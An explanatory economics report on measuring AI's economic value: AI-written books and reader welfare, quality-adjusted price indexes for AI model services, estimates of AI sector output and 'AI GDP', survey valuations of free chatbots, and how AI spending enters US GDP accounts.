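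A second comparison avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what each book earned from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books with no AI text, this revenue fell in seven of eight genres between those published in 2023 and those published in 2025, so weak AI books lowering the average can't fully explain the fall. Revenue rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI had spread latest and least. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking revenue from others, but there are only eight genres, and they differ in many ways besides AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the comparisons as associations and consider the net effect on welfare unclear, because readers may benefit from lower prices and more variety.

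The two studies are hard to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average human-written book received about as many projected ratings in 2025 as before. Their sample covers every category, including nonfiction and books from publishing houses, so it might not show a loss concentrated in self-published novels. Revenue per book can also fall because prices fall.

Revenue that moves from one author to another is not a loss to society. Some of it went to people who profited from AI. One AI book in the fiction sample earned $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's commission. A full account would add authors' gains and losses to readers' and subtract the time authors spent writing. An AI book that takes an afternoon to produce may be worthwhile even if few people read it.

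### Search costs and future books

In the nested logit model, readers know every title and choose among three million of them without spending time searching, so an extra book can never make anyone worse off. In practice, readers have to search. Suppose they gain $5 from each new book they would have chosen without AI. A 7% increase in that gain adds 35 cents per book, which is worth 84 seconds of a reader's time at $15 an hour. If the additional titles make readers browse for 90 seconds longer per book, the lost time outweighs the gain.

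Nobody has measured how much time this is. Star ratings help readers avoid poor books, and AI books do get fewer stars. But although Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated the content, it doesn't tell shoppers which books contain AI text. The model also treats disappointed and delighted readers the same, because it estimates a book's appeal from readers' decisions to pick it up. A survey of how much money readers would accept to give up AI books would reflect some of the lost time and disappointment, but only if readers knew which books used AI.

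The effect on future writing could be larger than either. The 7% estimate takes the human-written books of 2025 as given. If lower earnings eventually discourage human authors, some books that readers would have preferred will never appear. By the simplified formula, the gain would vanish if AI kept human authors from writing books whose total readership would have equaled about 13% of those authors' current readership (0.118 ÷ 0.882).

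Human-written releases have held steady so far, but AI has had worse effects on existing creators in other fields. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images crowded out non-AI images in a stock image market, though overall quality and variety rose. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with professional illustrators in which AI sped up the early stages of a picture but made further effort less rewarding. Many of them stopped sooner and accepted a worse result. Authors who do the same will finish more books, so productivity measured by the number of titles would rise even though the books were worse.

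## The price of AI model services

The AI services that wrote many of those books also keep changing in quality. A business that pays to run a leading AI model today gets much better answers than it did in 2023, sometimes at about the same price. Statisticians have to divide spending on AI by a price index to work out how much more AI companies produce, so they have to decide how to treat the better models. Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 7% a year to more than 99%.

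Businesses mostly buy access through an API and pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a word or part of one. Providers quote prices per million tokens.

### Three models at the same price

Suppose a company launches one new model a year. It charges $10 per million tokens for each, never changes a price and keeps the old models on sale. Each model scores one point higher than the last on a capability scale.

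| Model | Capability | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Price, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| B | 2 | | $10 | $10 |
| C | 3 | | | $10 |

Only model A is on sale in both year 1 and year 2, so a matched-model index compares A with itself and shows no change. Between years 2 and 3, it compares each of A and B with itself and again shows no change. The index stays at 100, even though by year 3 $10 buys a model two points better.

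This method can work well when old products have to compete on price. If the company had cut A's price to $5 when B arrived, the matched-model index would have recorded the cut. The method fails when sellers keep old prices the same and let customers move to the new product.

For a hedonic index, statisticians instead estimate the price of quality by comparing models on sale at the same time. Suppose each extra point of capability typically doubles the price across the rest of the market. At year-1 prices, a model as good as B would then have cost $20. B actually costs $10, so the price at constant quality has halved. If each model replaced the one before, the index would go from 100 to 50 to 25.

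If the old models stay on sale and every model has equal weight, the index falls more slowly, from 100 to 71 to 50, because average capability rises by only half a point a year. Weighting by sales would make the index fall faster if most customers had moved to the newest model.

This calculation depends on the rest of the market. If the dataset contained only A, B and C, all priced at $10, capability would have no relation to price, and even a hedonic index would stay at 100.

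### The time-dummy regression

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates both kinds of index for AI models. The hedonic index comes from this regression:

ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε

- p is the price that one provider posts for one model in one month.
- α is a constant that sets the general level of prices.
- θ is the model's capability.
- β is the price of capability, or how much the logarithm of the price rises with each extra unit of θ. In the example above it is ln 2, or 0.69.
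- δₜ is the effect of month t. It gives the difference between prices in that month and in the first month for models of equal capability.
- ε is everything else that makes a model cheap or expensive, such as its speed or its brand.

Economists call this a time-dummy regression because it includes a variable for each month that is 1 in that month and 0 in all others. The price index for month t is 100 × e^δₜ, so a month effect of −0.69 gives an index of 50.

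Any change in the index has two parts:

change in δ = change in average ln p − β × change in average θ

When B replaces A, the average price doesn't change and capability rises by one point, so the result is 0 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.69, which means the price at constant quality halves.

The price of capability can change over time, so Zhu runs the regression on 13 months of data at a time, keeps only the change in the final month, and links these changes into a single series. In one version of the estimates, β fell from 1.24 in the first window to 0.63 in the last, which means that sellers were charging a much smaller premium for better models.

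### Prices from January 2025 to July 2026

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. To measure capability, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, using a method from educational testing. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so that models tested only on hard benchmarks can be scored on the same scale as models tested only on easy ones. The main results use 496 models that have both prices and capability scores.

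The price per token fell about 7% a year by the matched-model method (a fall of 0.07 in its logarithm). It fell about 40% a year by the hedonic method (0.51 in logarithms), with a confidence interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89).

The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, because the mix shifted towards more expensive models even as individual models became slightly cheaper. Improvements in capability were worth 0.58 a year and account for all of the decline in the hedonic price, which changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

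Half of the fall in the index came in two months of 2025: February, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the panel, and September, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall overall. Its movements add up to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. An annual rate is therefore a rough summary of a few large steps, and it depends on which of them the period includes. Starting one month later, after the February releases, lowers the annual rate of decline from 40% to 35%.

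An earlier version of the study covered prices up to August 2026 and reported that they fell faster, by 0.73 a year in logarithms. Zhu then shortened the period because the August prices came from a different source. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the extra decline came from the change of source.

The index also uses list prices, while large customers often negotiate discounts. If those discounts grew, the prices they paid fell faster than the index. The index gives rarely used models the same weight as popular ones. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from the marketplace OpenRouter. The hedonic index for these models fell by 86% a year with equal weights and 95% when weighted by tokens used, while their matched-model index rose. This suggests that equal weights can understate the decline, but the data cover only one marketplace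 for one year.

### Dropping six suspect benchmarks

Ten benchmarks connect older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale. AI companies may have trained some models on questions from these tests, which would raise their scores without making them more capable. Zhu could check nine of the ten for this by comparing how models released in different years scored on each one, relative to their overall capability. Six showed differences that training on the test questions could explain, but so could other differences between models from different years.

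Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it substantially changed the price index under two of Zhu's three methods for handling errors in the capability scores. The table gives the annual fall in logarithms, with the percentage in brackets.

| Treatment of uncertain scores | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Average the results from 20 plausible sets of scores | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
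| Move uncertain scores towards the average for models that appeared in the same month | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Treat every score as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

Zhu chose the method in the top row before seeing the results. It is the most cautious when all ten benchmarks are included, because it tends to understate the price of capability. Removing the six benchmarks lowers the rate by 0.17 in the top row, too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.40 and 0.51 in the other two rows. Without them, only the estimate that treats scores as exact is clearly different from zero.

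A hedonic index depends on how far apart models score, so it can change even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose a $5 model scores 1 and a $10 model scores 2, so one point doubles the price. A year later, a new $10 model scores 3. It is one point better at the same price, so the index falls by 50%. Now suppose that removing a benchmark lowers the $5 model's score to 0 and doesn't affect the others. The ranking is the same, but it now takes two points to double the price. One point raises the price by 41%, so the index falls by 29%.

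Similarly, without the six benchmarks, average capability in Zhu's data rose by about as much as before, but the estimated price of a unit of capability fell by about half in the lower two rows of the table. Zhu can't say which treatment is right or whether the remaining four benchmarks are sound. Even so, the central estimate is at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate in every cell. Matched models probably miss most of the decline, but its size is very uncertain.

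### Price per token and price per task

Customers pay for tokens, but what they want is a finished task:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token halves and a model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. A newer model can also need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To get about 27% of them right, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token from GPT-5.2 was more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about three, while an index of token prices alone would have shown an increase.

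Zhu estimated a hedonic index per completed task and found no clear decline. One version rose by 0.31 a year in logarithms, another rose by 0.79, and the version chosen in advance fell by 0.48. All the confidence intervals include zero. These results don't show that the price per task stayed the same, either. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. A better estimate would require monthly records of token use.

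### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

Most research on AI prices tracks the lowest cost of reaching a chosen benchmark score, which avoids the need for a capability scale. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. They went through models in order of release, kept each one that reached the chosen score at a lower price than any before it, and fitted a trend to those prices.

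In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost 12 cents per million. Across all the benchmarks and scores studied, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and some covered only a few months. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models because their token prices are misleading.

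Later studies measured the cost of answering the questions, which takes token use into account. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. A summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compares two OpenAI models that can score 75% on GPQA Diamond. The older one, o3, cost 30 cents a question, while GPT-5.6 Luna, released less than 18 months later, cost about 0.04 cents.

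The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A study that includes many newly reached scores will therefore find a faster fall than one that follows older scores.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their regression, which is close to a hedonic one, relates the cost of running a benchmark to the model's score and the date. They restricted the main estimates to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

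Part of the gap between these studies and Zhu's 40% a year therefore comes from which models they include. A study of the cheapest way to reach a score assumes that customers always switch to the best value, while Zhu's index averages over everything on sale, including old models that are now poor value. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two capability levels. Its price per token fell by only 37% a year at the lower level and 57% at the higher one, whereas a thirteenfold fall is 92%. The studies also differ in the period, the required score and whether they count tokens or tasks. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level, so they can't be used to test the thirteenfold estimate.

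The cost of reaching a fixed score also differs from what people spend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were larger and used more tokens. A customer who always wants the best model can face rising bills while the price of last year's performance falls sharply. That customer may still gain, but an index for a fixed score can't measure how much. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring models that the cost of reaching a score is finite only if some model can reach it. A score that no model could reach last year therefore has no earlier price, which creates the same new-goods bias that affects books.

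Even the cost per benchmark question leaves out part of the cost of real work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Suppose a task costs $1 for the AI and $9 for an employee's time to check the result. A thirteenfold fall in the price of AI would cut the total from $10 to $9.08, or by 9%.

The OECD has also produced a quality-adjusted indicator of AI model prices. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. That rate is near the fast end of Zhu's own range, but the OECD indicator covers an earlier period and more kinds of model, including those that don't work mainly with text.

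### Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, use a fixed-performance price index to estimate the real output of the American AI sector. They find that it grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on computing power for AI grew by just over 140% a year. Their method has four steps:

1. They estimate how much electricity AI data centres use, convert it into hours of chip use, and multiply by rental prices. This puts spending at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
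2. They assume that half of the computing power goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and research.
3. For inference, they divide spending by an index of the cheapest model in each of several tiers of performance. The price per token falls by 97% a year. Because answers to benchmark questions grew 2.2 times as long each year, they reduce this to 94%, roughly a sixteenfold fall.
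4. For training, they use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year.

In 2024, spending on inference rose 2.45-fold. Multiplying that by 16 makes real output about 39 times as large, an increase of about 3,800%. The physical computing power used for training roughly tripled and each unit became nearly three times as effective, so training output rose about 780%.

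Korinek and McKelvey's total of 2,290% for 2024 is the simple average of the two increases, which is what a Laspeyres quantity index gives when each part has half of the spending. A Fisher index would take the geometric mean of the two growth factors and give about 1,750%. Both increases are very large, but the choice of average changes the result by more than 500 percentage points.

The inference index is a kind of matched-model index that matches tiers of performance instead of individual models. When a new model is priced below the others in its tier, the index counts the whole difference as a price cut, whereas an ordinary matched-model index counts none of it. A new tier enters the index only in its second month, so the index leaves out the gain from abilities that no earlier model had.

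The largest weakness is probably that this index follows only the cheapest models, while the spending covers all models. Suppose a business spends $100 a month on the same model at the same price for two years, so it gets the same service each month. If a rival releases an equally good model at a sixteenth of the price and the business doesn't switch, Korinek and McKelvey's method still records a sixteenfold rise in output. They acknowledge that people use more powerful models than they need for simple tasks.

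Their method also assumes an even split between training and inference, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, and stable profit margins. They estimate spending from the cost of computing but deflate inference by the price charged to customers. If companies cut prices by accepting lower margins, the calculation would count the price cut as higher output. But because the method starts from computing power, it includes free chatbots, which sales figures exclude.

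### "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025, they add $110 billion of training, which they count as investment, to $164 billion of AI services. They then subtract about $23 billion for electricity and labour, which leaves $251 billion.

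After quality adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year and reached $31 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars. That is more than the American economy produced in 2023. The figure is so large because it values 2025 output at 2023 prices, although nobody would have bought anything like that quantity at those prices. New-task uplift overstates value in the same way when it credits the engineer's data dashboard with ten hours, although it was worth only one. AI GDP may be a useful index of productive capacity, but it doesn't measure what customers gained. Most AI services are also inputs to other businesses, so growth in these services doesn't add directly to ordinary GDP.

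### Is a benchmark gain a gain in economic value?

Every quality adjustment in these studies relies on benchmark scores or a similar measure of performance. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that it is uncertain how well benchmarks reflect economic usefulness, and describe their figures as measures of potential. Cottier and colleagues add that benchmarks miss qualities such as speed, and developers can tune a model to a test without making it more useful elsewhere. Zhu's scale includes two benchmarks designed around paid work, but only 11 models had scores on one and 12 on the other, so they have little effect on the results.

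Cheaper performance can also be worth less than the fall in price suggests. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month to have AI sort a million emails, and the price falls by 94%. The same job now costs $60, so the company saves $940. If it keeps spending $1,000, it can sort about 16 million emails, but it may have only a million that matter. Statisticians divide the $1,000 by the new price, so the output index rises sixteenfold whether or not the extra emails matter. Sorting those extra 15 million emails might be worth little more than the $940 it costs.

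A small gain in a test score can also be worth more than it seems. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time finishes the task without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. A gain of four percentage points on a test of single steps could turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that mostly works without it.

A hedonic index handles this problem better than a fixed-score index because it values capability by what sellers charge for it. If customers don't care about a higher score, companies can't charge much more for it, so β will be small and the index will fall slowly. But posted prices also reflect costs, subsidies and competition, and β is still the price of a benchmark score, so the regression can't correct for a benchmark that leaves out what customers care about.

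### One rise in spending, five rates of real growth

To see how much the price index matters, suppose that spending on AI services grows by 140% in a year. Real output then grows by:

2.40 ÷ price index − 1

With Zhu's matched-model rate, the index is 0.93 and real output grows by 157%. With the hedonic rate, it is 0.60 and real output grows by 300%. The next table adds the other price measures.

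| Price measure | Annual fall in price | Real growth if spending grows 140% |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 157% |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 300% |
| OECD indicator | 58% | about 480% |
| Emberson and Roodman, fixed score | 92% | about 3,000% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference only | 94% | about 3,700% |

Korinek and McKelvey's published total is lower than the bottom row, though still over 2,000%, because half of the spending goes to training.

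The table shows how sensitive the result is to the price index. It does not give five estimates of the same thing, because the sources cover different products and periods. Zhu's prices are for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. The OECD indicator covers more types of model and ends when Zhu's series begins. Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of answering benchmark questions since 2023. Korinek and McKelvey's spending figure is the rental value of American computing power from 2023 to 2025, including training that no customer buys directly.

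Some of the range would remain even if everyone used the same data. Zhu's six hedonic estimates all cover the same models and months, but the real growth they imply from the 140% rise in spending varies from 237% to 484%.

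## The value of free chatbots to their users

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, but that can't work for a service people use for free. Many people use free chatbots, and their spending stays at zero when those chatbots improve. Economists have instead tried to value free services by asking users how much money they would accept to go without them.

### Why a free service barely counts in GDP

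GDP values what households buy at the price they pay. A million people paying $20 a month for a chatbot add $240 million a year to household consumption, but the same people using a free version add nothing. Some free services earn money from advertising, but *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) points out that advertisers pay for people's attention, regardless of how much those people benefit from the service.

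GDP can fall when people become better off. A household that used to buy a phone and a camera might now buy a phone with a built-in camera for the price of the old phone. The household saves the price of the camera and loses nothing, but GDP falls by that amount. The same happens when a family cancels a $50 homework service because a free chatbot does the job just as well.

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to count what GDP leaves out. In the simplest version, economists add the value of free services to national income. The median American user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million users, that adds $102 billion to GDP in 2017 and raises total growth since 2003 from 28.8% to 29.5%.

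A second version uses a reservation price for the years before Facebook existed. Economic growth is 1.83% a year excluding Facebook and 1.84%, 1.91% or 2.20% including it, depending on the method used to estimate the reservation price.

### The estimate for generative AI

In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, applied the idea to generative AI. They estimated that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from it in 2024. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, shows the arithmetic:

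82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months = $97 billion

The full study, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, matching the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value per user.

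| | Article of August 2025 | Survey of July 2025 | Survey of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | about $3 | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 82 million | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The sources give different dates for the first survey. Collis's slides date it to the end of 2024. The full study reports the same $98 for July 2025, and the only December 2024 survey it mentions was smaller and had a median of 52 cents. If the study is right, the $97 billion combines 2025 values with 2024 user numbers, and the rise to $116 billion comes entirely from a higher user count.

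According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the latest figure is $183 billion for July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth over those months came from new users.

These totals are much larger than what AI companies earn from consumers. Collis puts American revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion in 2024, which would mean users received 93% of the combined gain. For 2025, the full study uses a worldwide figure of $14.2 billion, about a twelfth of the March 2026 surplus. That figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and excludes sales to businesses. Korinek and McKelvey's much broader estimate of American AI services in 2025 was $164 billion.

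### Hypothetical and real offers

Nobody who answered the AI surveys had to give anything up. The Facebook studies were stricter. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200. Anyone selected who had agreed to leave Facebook got the money only after staying off it for a month, which the researchers checked. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, later made real offers to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries and paid out about $14,400 to 113 of them. (Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta.)

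Collis reports that real offers produced values for Facebook 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. Perhaps people find it easy to say they would quit when nobody will hold them to it. If chatbot users behave in the same way, the AI estimates are far too low, but a single comparison for a social network is weak evidence about chatbots. A test with real offers would be harder to run with them, because researchers would have to check that participants avoided every chatbot and every AI answer in a search engine.

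Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that changes over time are more reliable than levels, since a similar bias in each survey will mostly cancel out. That is reasonable if the bias is stable, but the bias may change while people are still learning what chatbots are good for.

Converting monthly values to yearly ones is also uncertain. In the 2019 study, people wanted 4.5 times as much to give up Facebook for a month as for a week, roughly in proportion to the time. The GDP-B paper reports that hypothetical answers for a year were about ten times the monthly value, but the generative AI study suggests that users might want more than twelve times as much to give up chatbots for a year as for a month. Multiplying by ten instead of twelve would lower the March 2026 total from $172 billion to $144 billion.

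### A few users account for most of the total

In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but the average amount users required was $124.50. The average is much higher because some users, including the 12% who refused even $500, value these tools very highly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't count any value above $500, a choice they describe as cautious.

The choice of cap matters a great deal. The published median and average are consistent with this demand curve:

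share of users who refuse $p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.48)^0.41)

More than two thirds of the average comes from the part of the curve above $100. Because the exponent is below 1, the average grows without limit as the cap rises. The next table applies different caps to the same answers and the same 115 million users.

| Value used for each user | Per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.48 | $16 billion |
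| Average, capped at $200 | about $64 | about $89 billion |
| Average, capped at $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Average, capped at $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The curve also fits worst around $500, where accuracy matters most. It implies that about 18% of users would refuse that offer, but only 12% did in the survey. Fewer than 300 people saw each offer.

In principle, the average is the right number for estimating a total, since the total is the average times the number of users. But a few careless or extreme answers can change the average a lot. The GDP-B paper and the 13-country study used medians, the first explicitly to limit the influence of extreme answers. With the median, the estimated value of generative AI to Americans in March 2026 would be $16 billion a year, about the same as the $14.2 billion of consumer revenue. The conclusion that users get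 nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on using the average.

### What people accept and what they would pay

Consumer surplus is usually based on what people would pay for a product, but the surveys ask how much money they would accept to give it up. A student with little spare money might pay at most $10 a month for a chatbot but turn down $100 a month to give it up. Both answers can be sincere, because income limits only what the student can pay.

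According to the 2019 study, the gap between what people would accept to give up a good and what they would pay for it can be very large for free digital goods, because people aren't used to paying for them and may name a low price in protest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people would accept is the right measure for something they already have. That choice is defensible, but it means the $172 billion is not an estimate of what AI companies could have charged. It also isn't directly comparable with the surplus from AI-written books, which Reimers and Waldfogel inferred from readers' choices at actual prices.

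### Competing services and replaced ones

The AI surveys ask about all AI tools together, which avoids the serious undercount that can come from valuing each tool separately and adding the results. Suppose someone uses two equally good chatbots and would want $1 to give up either one but $50 to give up both. Adding the two separate values gives $2 instead of $50. *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?* (2019), by Brynjolfsson and Collis, reports that people asked for more to give up a whole category of digital goods than the sum of their values for the applications in it.

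The error goes the other way for goods that people use together, making the sum too high. If a chatbot is useless without an internet connection, and someone wants the connection only for the chatbot, that person would demand as much to give up either one as to give up both, so adding the two amounts counts the same value twice. The 13-country study adds up values for ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, and gets $2.52 trillion a year, or 6% of the countries' GDP. Some of those services compete and others complement one another, so it isn't clear whether the total is too high or too low.

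Chatbots can also make the alternatives worse. Suppose a programmer gets $30 a month of value from a free online forum. The programmer then switches to a chatbot worth $40 a month, and the people who answered questions on the forum switch too, so it closes. In a survey, the programmer would now ask for $40 a month to give up the chatbot, despite being only $10 a month better off than when the forum was active. This is a realistic worry. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites several studies showing that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT came out.

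The GDP-B paper answers a similar objection by arguing that GDP already records the decline of a replaced product. That is true of a paid text-messaging service, but a free forum was never counted in GDP, so neither GDP nor the survey records its loss.

### What technical workers would give up

METR asked the 349 technical workers in its 2026 survey a similar question. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, far above the $500 cap in the national surveys.

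The figure fits surprisingly well with what the same people reported about their work. If pay always matched the value of someone's work, a worker with a value uplift of 1.4x, the lowest of the survey's medians, would lose 29% of their pay without AI (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4). A worker with an uplift of 2x, the highest median, would lose half.

METR nevertheless considers the evidence weak. It didn't have the respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. The most basic problem is that employers, not workers, receive most of the value of faster work. A salaried engineer who gets less done for a month will usually still be paid in full, and so has no obvious reason to give up 29%. Some respondents may have answered as if they were the employer.

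To improve the question, METR suggests taking away some people's AI tools for a month, asking employers what the tools are worth to them, and asking about other work tools as well. If people said they would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar software, their answer about AI would mean much less.

### Time saved on unpaid work

Much chatbot use is unrelated to work. In March 2026, 51% of the users in the American survey said they didn't use generative AI for work. OpenAI reported in 2026 that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were not about work, as Blank and colleagues note.

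Household production is economists' term for unpaid work at home, such as cooking, filling in tax forms and helping children with algebra. Suppose a chatbot cuts the time a parent spends on a tax return from three hours to one. The parent gains two hours, but GDP doesn't change because nobody bought anything. Paid working hours don't change either, so measured productivity stays the same. If the parent used to pay an accountant and now uses the free chatbot instead, GDP falls.

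Blank and colleagues looked for such savings in browsing records from over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other differences between households, they used each household's browsing in 2021, because households that already spent a lot of time on sites whose work a chatbot can do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They estimate that adopting it raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold and left the time spent on productive tasks, such as education and job searches, unchanged. Using a model of how people divide their time, they conclude that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

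An efficiency gain is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. If productive browsing took as long as before, the extra leisure time must have come from phones, offline activities or something else the data don't cover. The model instead assumes that people who browse more would normally do more productive tasks too, and it treats the lack of such an increase as greater efficiency. In the model, the published percentages also equal the true speedup raised to a power of about 0.16, so the speedup itself would be between 33-fold and 500-fold. The study is better evidence that households use ChatGPT for unpaid work than of how much time they save.

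Economists could value unpaid time at a wage, but the results can differ greatly from what people say in surveys. The GDP-B paper mentions a rough calculation in which each American Facebook user spends 240 hours a year on the site and each hour is worth $20. The total is $970 billion, nearly ten times the $102 billion estimated from real offers. Time spent would be an especially poor guide to a chatbot's value, because a better chatbot may finish the job sooner.

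### Why the total should not be added to GDP

The March 2026 surplus equals about 0.6% of American GDP, but GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from everything else too. In the 2019 study, people ranked a year without toilets at home as worse than earning $20,000 less, yet GDP includes only what households pay for plumbing. Adding the surplus from chatbots to GDP without adding the surplus from toilets would greatly overstate the importance of chatbots.

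The economics blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) makes a similar objection to GDP-B. Economists who value only some goods may miss others whose benefits are shrinking. The best reply is that GDP-B is mainly meant to measure growth, and the surplus from an old good such as toilets hardly changes from year to year. This reply works for old goods that stay the same, but not for goods that chatbots are replacing.

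Adding the surplus to GDP would also count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the users surveyed in March 2026 used AI for their jobs, and the median value was about $9 a month higher for them than for similar people who didn't. Suppose a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month with a chatbot and so would not give it up for less than $300 a month. GDP already includes those earnings, so adding the translator's survey answer would count the same $300 again.

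## AI in US GDP and productivity statistics

GDP leaves out most of the benefit that people get from free chatbots, but it includes much of what households, firms and foreigners pay for AI. American statisticians have no separate category for AI and record it under software, computing equipment, research and various services. A dollar of AI spending can raise GDP by a dollar, by part of a dollar or not at all, depending on who spends it and on what.

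### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

GDP is the sum of final purchases:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A firm's purchase is final only if statisticians class it as investment, which usually means the firm will use it for more than a year. Anything the firm uses up sooner is an intermediate input. Its cost is already in the price of whatever the firm sells, so adding it to GDP separately would count it twice.

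| Purchase | Where statisticians record it | Direct effect of $1 on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household subscribes to an American chatbot | Household consumption | +$1 |
| A law firm pays an American AI company by the token | Intermediate input | None |
| A bank pays its own programmers to build an AI system | Investment in software | +$1 |
| A cloud company buys servers made in the US | Investment | +$1 |
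| A cloud company buys imported servers | Investment, minus imports | None |
| A German company subscribes to an American chatbot | Exports | +$1 |

Most AI revenue is in the middle rows of the table. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Software Eating the World?* that AI chips brought in about $180 billion worldwide in 2025, and AI software and cloud services $72 billion. Chips are investment goods. Businesses bought most of the software and services and used them mainly as inputs.

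Imports can greatly reduce how much data centre investment adds to GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese press summary of research by Federal Reserve staff, reports that American plans for data centre investment have passed $1 trillion and that imports offset part of the boost to growth. The rest of the boost is real output, but it comes from building data centres and doesn't show that anyone who uses AI has become more productive.

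### A law firm buys AI services

Suppose an AI company sells $10 million of services to a law firm, which sells $100 million of legal services to households. The AI company buys no inputs, so its value added is $10 million. The law firm's value added is $90 million, and GDP is $100 million.

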